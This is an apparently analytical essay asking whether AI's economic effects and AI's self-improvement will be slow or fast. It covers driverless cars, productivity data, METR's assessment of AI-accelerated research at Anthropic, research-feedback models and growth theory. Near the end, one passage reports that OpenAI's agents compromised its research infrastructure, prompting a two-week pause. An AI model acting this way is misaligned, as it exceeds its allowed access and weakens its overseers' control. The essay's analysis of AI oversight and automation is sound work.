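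The article first argues that users have to change little to adopt AI. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor needed meetings, a contract, integration with its computer systems and staff training, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot just types in the treatment plan. Because AI is general and works in ordinary language, people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal, often without telling their employer. The article cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

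Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures don't settle whether AI's economic effects must wait decades, because they describe doctors adding AI to their existing work. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor was also the easy step, and it brought the smallest gains. Bick and colleagues' description of American AI use as "widespread but shallow" fits this early stage.

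Unlike a motor in an old factory, the model behind a chatbot improves every few months and can take on more of the job without the user buying anything new.

AI might also do the reorganising. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of the essay and possible replies to it, suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. Agents can already draft procedures and training material, and write the software that links two databases. In the example of the firm with 100 employees, if agents did the work of eight of the ten employees assigned to the redesign, measured output would dip by 2% instead of 10%.

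AI systems could not do all of this work. Somebody has to decide which department loses its budget and who is responsible when the new system makes a mistake, and much of the knowledge of how a firm works is in its employees' heads. The companies selling AI seem to agree, as OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to get its models working there. AI's help is therefore likely to matter most where the obstacle is technical labour, and least where people disagree about what the change should be.

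If existing firms won't change, new ones can start without the old departments and habits. AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace, and Second Thoughts mentions Uber, which grew despite ignoring taxi laws. Uber arrived in New York in 2011 and by 2017 carried more passengers than the city's yellow taxis. New firms were important in electrification too, because a company putting up its first building had no steam engine to replace.

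Even a new company that doubles its market share every year needs nine years to grow from 0.1% of the market to half. Online shops bypassed the old stores, but 30 years after Amazon's founding they had about 16% of American retail sales. Amazon had to build warehouses, while Uber needed only drivers who already had cars. A new hospital or factory probably couldn't grow like Uber, but an AI-based accountancy or software firm should be able to come closer, provided customers trust it and regulators let it operate.

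### What held up driverless cars?

Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as their main example of a speed limit. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. But driverless cars had to learn on real roads, where a mistake could kill someone, so developers could expand their tests only gradually. Google's project, now called Waymo, began in 2009, gave its first ride on public roads without a backup driver in 2015, and opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020.

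For most of that time, the technology was the obstacle. Prospect points to the number of unusual situations a car meets. At one stage, Waymo's parked cars kept a neighbourhood awake by honking at each other at night.

AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after ten or 20 hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving cars needed many years because the AI of the time learned inefficiently, and future AI may not. This is a good reply about learning, but a company also has to prove that its car is safe. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 90 million miles driven. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of driving *m* million miles without a death would be e^(−*m*/90). That chance falls to 5% at about 270 million miles, so even a perfect driver would have to cover that distance to show with 95% confidence that it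 was safer than average. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation in 2016 and found that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years.

Waymo has now driven that far. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the analysis in November. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury crashes takes fewer miles and gives a more reliable result. Americans together drive 270 million miles in about 45 minutes.

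People adopted Waymo quickly once the service worked. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than half a million by November 2026. Weekly rides rose fivefold in the first 11 months and then doubled within the next 19, so growth has slowed unless the latest figure is well above half a million. Waymo can't start serving a new city the same day, as a chatbot company can, because it has to buy cars, find depots, test local streets and, in many places, get a permit.

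The freeway ban shows how these limits combine. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month, according to Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

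Kapoor and colleagues, writing the day before the ban, had cited opposition to driverless cars as a case of people protecting the status quo against a safer technology. That doesn't describe this episode very well. The regulator stepped in because the cars had misread situations that most human drivers would understand, and a good average record did not prevent it. Every Waymo car also runs much the same software, so a fault in a few is a reason to restrict them all. (A repair can reach all of them quickly too.)

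The boldest companies have not always set the pace either. Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, was expanding fast when one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in 2024.

Driverless cars will probably be among the slower AI applications to spread, because they need expensive hardware and their errors can't be undone. Programmers, by contrast, can run an agent's code in a test environment and discard it if it fails. They went from autocomplete to agents that write most of their code in about four years. Much office work falls between these cases, so a single estimate of AI's delay for the whole economy would obscure the differences between kinds of work.

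### Productivity and jobs since ChatGPT

The American economy looked ordinary in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted that GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He thinks the normal-technology view fits much of this evidence, but he takes seriously the possibility that self-improving AI will prove it wrong.

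Recent productivity figures are more encouraging for AI's supporters. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade, and suggested that the rising part of the J-curve had begun.

Workers' reports roughly indicate how much AI contributed to this. On Bick and colleagues' figures, the share of working hours that AI saves has grown by about 0.34 percentage points a year since the third quarter of 2024. If workers used all the saved time to produce more, AI would explain about a quarter of the 1.3-point improvement Brynjolfsson described. The true share could be lower, since some people spend the saved time on other things, or higher, since the survey doesn't count work that AI agents do alone. Productivity grew about as fast in 2024, when people used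 AI less, which suggests that something else was also helping.

In the survey behind *Firm Data on AI*, executives at more than 80% of firms said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Building AI has had a more visible effect than using it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. The figure overstates the boost to the economy, because the United States imports much of the equipment. But the pattern resembles that of the late 1990s, when computer makers contributed much of the early gain.

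The effect on jobs is harder to find. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Radiologists' employment and pay are still rising. Narayanan doubts that the reason is any identified advantage radiologists have over AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

Young workers may be the exception. In an August 2025 study of payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for one employer can't explain the result. However, the decline started when chatbots were still fairly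 weak, and just after technology companies had ended a hiring spree as interest rates rose. AI probably caused some of the decline, but 13% is too high an estimate of its effect if the hiring slowdown and higher interest rates hit beginners hardest.

Broader studies from the same period found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to government records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when the internet arrived, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT. All three studies came before agents could do a day's programming, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the AI of late 2026.

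Executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* expect the effects to grow, predicting that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. The productivity gain is just under half a percentage point a year, a quarter of the extra growth in America between 1995 and 2004. But it would arrive within about six years of ChatGPT's launch, whereas the computer boom started 14 years after the IBM PC. The executives are guessing, but their forecast seems more likely than a wait of several decades, because AI already saves about 2% of working hours and firms can use that time without rebuilding anything. Factories made large gains from electricity in the 1920s only after their owners rebuilt them, and few firms outside software have begun comparable changes.

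## Can AI speed up its own development in a way computers and phones did not?

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for more than 50 years, but phones are almost no help in designing better phones. In 1971 a small team at Intel drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor, with about 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. Two years later researchers at Berkeley released SPICE, a program that simulates a circuit before anyone builds it. Leading AI processors now have more than 200 billion transistors. Their designers write code that describes what the chip should do, and software decides where nearly all the transistors go.

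Computers did the calculating and drawing for chip design, but people had to invent each new manufacturing method. Chips improved at a roughly constant rate, and even that took a growing number of researchers. AI's help with AI research can be just as limited. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had made an important part of the code for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. AI can clearly improve AI, but the feedback may be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

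### The returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a simple model of this feedback. Forethought is an Oxford research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its model depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. In the scenario considered here, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

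1. Once software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month.
2. Ideas get harder to find. Total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers do that work in half the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

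The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | The same time | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 11 days | 6.3 months |

Taken literally, an *r* of 1.2 would produce an infinite number of doublings in just over nine months. That is impossible, so software must reach some limit first, and nobody knows how far away that limit is. An *r* below one rules out runaway acceleration, but progress can still be rapid. At 0.8, software in this example becomes 1,000 times as efficient in about two years.

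Chips had a much higher *r* than this. Their density doubled about every two years while research effort doubled about once a decade, which makes *r* about five. There was no explosion because denser chips did not do the research, so the research workforce grew only as fast as companies could hire. Forecasts of an explosion in AI therefore depend at least as much on AI taking over all the research as on the value of *r*.

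The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, without duplicating each other or waiting for experiments, and that *r* stays the same as the easy ideas run out. Forethought cites a study of algorithms in which nearly half of the types hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. AI software has so far been in the faster-improving group.

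Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought put the doubling time of language models' efficiency at about six months, a compromise between eight months for training them and about four for running them. It concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put *r* above one. New abilities don't count as efficiency gains, so the true figure could be higher. In a later paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI studied older kinds of software and got about 0.8 for a chess program and 1.4 for computer vision. These estimates fall on both sides of one, so we can't tell from them whether progress would speed up or slow down.

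### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best attempt so far to measure the feedback directly. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

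Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

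METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

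Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The company also withheld estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw this evidence, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the public data alone would justify. But METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

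Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

Anthropic had been more cautious in August, saying publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning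 threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets another threshold, which is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR thinks the rate of progress has probably doubled already, while Anthropic officially only expects it to.

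### A jump or a late start?

dprkay's rival reading of Anthropic's scores combines one large step, when the Mythos models arrived, with a smaller acceleration. METR's answer is that a step alone can't explain the data and that training compute did not start growing faster. Mowshowitz adds that the case for a step without any lasting acceleration works only for public models. Including the newest unreleased ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

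This answer doesn't rule out a step combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay still finds a step hard to avoid because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7 used less compute than the long-term trend allowed, the Mythos models could be larger even if training compute stayed on that trend. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. Some of METR's interviews also suggest causes other than AI. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted named hiring among the biggest factors, and a third preferred an explanation, redacted by Anthropic, that had nothing to do with AI.

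A second challenge comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company has sped up only once, by about the same factor. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic may simply have been late to train its models to reason on a large scale.

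This reading fits both the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and the nearly constant rate at which the overall Epoch index has risen since 2024. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its scores started rising faster, so the explanation also requires a delay of several months. OpenAI could provide a better test, because if AI assistance is the cause, its scores should accelerate a second time as its researchers hand more work to agents.

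### How much faster must researchers work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation starts from the two sources of model improvement, better software and more training compute. If each normally provides half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally provides two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

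Software progress needs both researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing doesn't change, progress grows with the square root of research labour. Improving software two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times as much labour after several months of acceleration. AI would have to let each researcher do ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve this, because they would get in each other's way.

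Other estimates of the speed-up needed to double overall progress vary widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about fivefold and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40-fold.

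Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now report a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to her own figure, but this is weak support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, wording and broad answer categories, and cited its own evidence that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it, according to The Decoder. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer from this how much AI had sped up the researchers' work overall. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work. Output could then only double, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise means either that AI sped up the other work too, or that people now produce code they would not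 have bothered with before. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so AI has not sped up everything equally.

### Three links in the loop

AI could soon automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two forecasts: that AI will soon do all the work of AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even if the amount of computing stays the same. METR's findings made him much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second.

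He divides the loop into three links, and if any of them is weak enough, progress will not keep accelerating.

| Link | Davidson's view since METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Stronger, but computing could still hold it back |
| More research effort produces better models | Slightly stronger |

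He made the first change because a moderate rise in capability scores seems to have greatly increased useful labour. The third link looks stronger because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than he had expected. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this link's strength by more, since something must have made progress faster.

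The second link is the most disputed. Davidson argues that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without faster growth in computing. If so, this would refute the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which more labour achieves almost nothing unless computing grows with it. It would still be unclear whether extra labour alone could make research ten times faster. Davidson expects that automating research would make progress two to three times faster, even if progress did not keep accelerating after that.

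### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers have to test most ideas to find out whether they work. They train one model with the new method and another without it, then compare the results. A method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so the most informative experiments often need the most computing power. Even a million AI researchers with plenty of ideas couldn't test them without spare chips.

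Greenblatt uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With fixed computing, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and 100 times the labour makes it 12.6 times as fast. The returns diminish, but there is no ceiling on the speed of progress. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, the wait for them would set a ceiling under Amdahl's law, however much labour a company added.

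Economists can't yet say which description is closer. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in 2025 with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis, labour could easily replace computing, but when they allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, labour could hardly replace it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula to challenge METR's 80% estimate. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. If researcher productivity and computing both double relative to their earlier trends, progress also doubles, but the extra computing accounts for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that counting this computing reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

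This also weakens Davidson's case on the second link, because he assumed that only labour had accelerated. METR's statement about training compute doesn't clearly settle the matter, since experiments can use compute that never goes into a final training run. However, Tadepalli reasons from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the company has not published enough for anyone to check what it did. The company might also have had no reason to buy the extra compute if AI had not made its researchers faster.

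The forecasts from Forethought's model also depend on how researchers count computing. Suppose software efficiency and computing for experiments both double every six months, and the number of researchers doubles every year. These round numbers are close to recent experience.

| Assumption | *r* | Each doubling after AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Only researchers count as effort | 2 | 29% less time than the last |
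| Computing also counts, and stays fixed from then on | 1.4 | 13% more time |
| Computing also counts, but experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves | 1.4 | 17% less time |

In the first row, *r* is too high because it attributes to researchers gains that extra computing helped produce. In the second, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, a 46% increase. Progress would then keep accelerating only if *r* were above 1.8. This limit does not apply in the third row because each software improvement lets the same chips run more experiments. The same history is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

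Forethought considers it plausible that experiments will need less computing, because better algorithms have already reduced the computing that training requires. The same gains could shorten the months-long training of each new generation of models, which is the other main obstacle in its analysis. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to train a model of the same quality in half the time gives up the better model that the full run would have produced. Algorithms that help only at large scale would be a further obstacle.

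AI that does research also needs chips to run. OpenAI said in September that the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and that the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. dprkay estimates that spending by those heavy users doubled between 10 July and 15 August. Even if OpenAI's own cost is a tenth of the customer price, it could afford only a few more doublings. After that, AI labour can keep growing only if each chip does more work.

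Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Bottlenecks may still limit acceleration over a longer period, since computing power matters more as other delays disappear.

### What the companies measure

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

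Anthropic measures AI's role in its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of automation for cars. The scale runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. One level below the top, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

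To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. That copy may share the first one's blind spots or overrate Claude's work, as the AI judge did in the Remote Labor Index.

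The jump from under 1% to 26% may also overstate the change in what Claude can do. In February, many kinds of work could have been just below the line between collaborating and leading, so a moderate improvement could have pushed them all over it. The share also doesn't show how much each task matters, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without affecting the step that holds up the next model.

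OpenAI found that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing had grown too, so agents were not the only reason for the increase. The agents' running time can also include watching a training run or pursuing a bad idea.

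OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. Agents were especially good at fixing problems with research systems. Attendance fell at the regular sessions several teams held to help researchers with such problems, and one team stopped holding them. Fixing these problems faster can save researchers a lot of waiting, but it doesn't settle which experiments are worth running.

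### Is research a bundle of tasks?

Arvind Narayanan expects AI to do every well-specified task and people to keep the work that falls between those tasks. On that view, AI could do every task these companies list without automating research. In a 2025 comment that Willison quotes, Narayanan asks whether you could divide your job into well-defined tasks so that automating all of them would automate the job. He suspects that most people would say no, and that such a division seems plausible only for jobs we don't understand well.

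The evidence suggests that AI is moving toward what he predicted for precisely specified tasks, but it is not there yet. OpenAI's agents still fail at many programming tasks that researchers give them. But AI is quickly taking over some research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models must reproduce published results from the original code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

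The CRUX trial also supports the claim that research is more than a set of tasks, since its agents were much better at engineering than at judgement. However, AI can make research much faster without automating all of it. If the human part takes a tenth of the time and doesn't get quicker, research could still go up to ten times as fast. Narayanan's argument is therefore a better objection to limitless acceleration than to METR's estimate of a doubling.

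In a July 2026 interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan says people will keep the remaining work because of "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody has thought to plan for. This is partly a prediction about what people will be willing to hand over. A bad decision in AI research usually wastes computing rather than injuring someone, and a company that fears losing to its rivals has a strong reason to let AI decide more. But letting AI decide more also carries risk. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. People stepped in and slowed the research, as Narayanan's view would suggest.

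It's less certain that the work between tasks will remain human. Willison, a programmer, finds that AI already helps him decide what to do and verify the results, although he thinks his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem. OpenAI's researchers have also credited their coding agent with some research insights. Narayanan describes the present division of labour well, but his argument doesn't rule out AI learning to choose research questions. AI would need that ability to improve itself without people, which better chips never did.

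### Dates for full automation

Forecasters tend to expect AI to do all the research within about two years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both companies have commercial reasons to be optimistic, though Anthropic has also called for a way to pause development.

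According to Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A simple S-curve through the two published shares, under 1% in February and 26% in August, would pass 90% as early as February 2027. But two points are too few to show where the curve levels off, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

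Cotra goes further, calculating that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require all of Davidson's links to stay strong as AI takes over the research. Neither METR nor the companies have published a test in which computing and staff stay constant while successive models do the research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Outsiders trying to do either depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

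## Could AI raise the rate of economic growth more than computers and phones did?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, apart from interruptions such as the Great Depression. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that this pace has been stable even though desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet transformed daily life without changing the long-run rate either, and the faster productivity growth of 1995 to 2004 did not last.

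One explanation, from Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is that the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. AI could therefore matter as much as computers did and still leave growth at 2%. To raise the rate, AI would have to take over work faster than earlier machines did, or remove a limit that they left in place.

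Forecasters who expect AI to raise economic growth more than computers and phones did often compare it with the Industrial Revolution, because that was the last time the growth rate rose and stayed higher.

### Hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into three "growth modes": hunting, farming and industry. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he found that world output grew exponentially in each mode, multiplying by a few hundred, and that each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He thought this "weakly suggests" that another mode could begin within a century.

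Hanson's 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the world economy's doubling time at 15 years. If the economy grew a hundred times as fast, it would double every 55 days. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years for the new doubling time. An economy that doubles every four years grows 19% a year, while one that doubles every month becomes 4,096 times as large in a year. Hanson thought the shift to faster growth might come within about 50 years, of which 28 have now passed.

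The range is so wide partly because there have been only two earlier transitions to learn from. The data are also poor. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BC, so Hanson relied mainly on a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had used population estimates for the distant past. If people lived close to subsistence, population is a reasonable guide to output, but errors in the population or output estimates could greatly change the apparent growth rates.

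It is also unclear whether separate growth modes existed. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why growth is much faster now than in the distant past. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* explores this possibility, in which a larger economy produces more innovation and so grows faster. But growth in the richest countries has not sped up for over a century, so a forecaster needs a reason to expect the acceleration to resume.

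### When machines replace workers

Economists have a possible reason why AI could raise growth more than computers and phones did. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when people in richer countries started having fewer children. AI could restore it if machines can do the work of people, because people can build machines much faster than they can raise children.

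A standard production function shows where the change comes in:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* is the state of technology. With these exponents, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines. Doubling both capital and workers doubles output.

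If machines can do everything workers do, society can increase *L* by building more machines. Labour becomes another kind of capital, and the formula reduces to *Y* = *A* × *K*. Doubling capital then doubles output, and output no longer depends on the number of people.

Machines that do research also improve *A*. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate for the American economy that implies doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by about 25%. If an economy doubles both its capital and its research effort but still depends on a fixed number of workers, output rises by a factor of 1.23 × 1.25, or about 1.5, so each further round of investment is harder to pay for. If machines do all the work, the same doubling raises output by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. The economy can more than double its investment in the next round, and growth keeps accelerating.

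Growth can be very fast in this theory even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if a digital worker as productive as the average American cost $15,000 in computing hardware and people invested about 20% of output. They based the price on the cost of chips and a rough estimate of how much calculation a human brain does. The price does not include a robot body, which a digital worker would need for much of what the average American worker does.

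The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. If the exponent on *K* is even slightly below one, each extra machine adds less than the last and growth eventually slows. This is a good objection to the version of the model without new ideas, but when machines also do research, growth accelerates as long as the exponent is above 0.68, because better technology makes up for the diminishing returns to capital.

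Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century. They name regulation and shortages of land and energy among the things that could prevent it.

### The work that remains

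The theory requires machines to replace workers in nearly every task. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may instead depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. When *σ* is below one, tasks complement each other, so no amount of one can make up for having none of another. When *σ* is zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions.

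Suppose office work and manual work each account for half of all costs, and *σ* is 0.5. Output is then

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*O* + 0.5/*M*)

where *O* and *M* are the amounts of office and manual work, both starting at one. If AI multiplies office work by ten, output rises to 1.82. If office work becomes unlimited and free, output only doubles, because manual work still holds it back. This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy. If AI does 90% of the work by cost instead of half, output can rise tenfold.

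Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for infinite productivity in tasks that make up a share *s* of costs:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

The results depend heavily on *σ*.

| Share of costs automated | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
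| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

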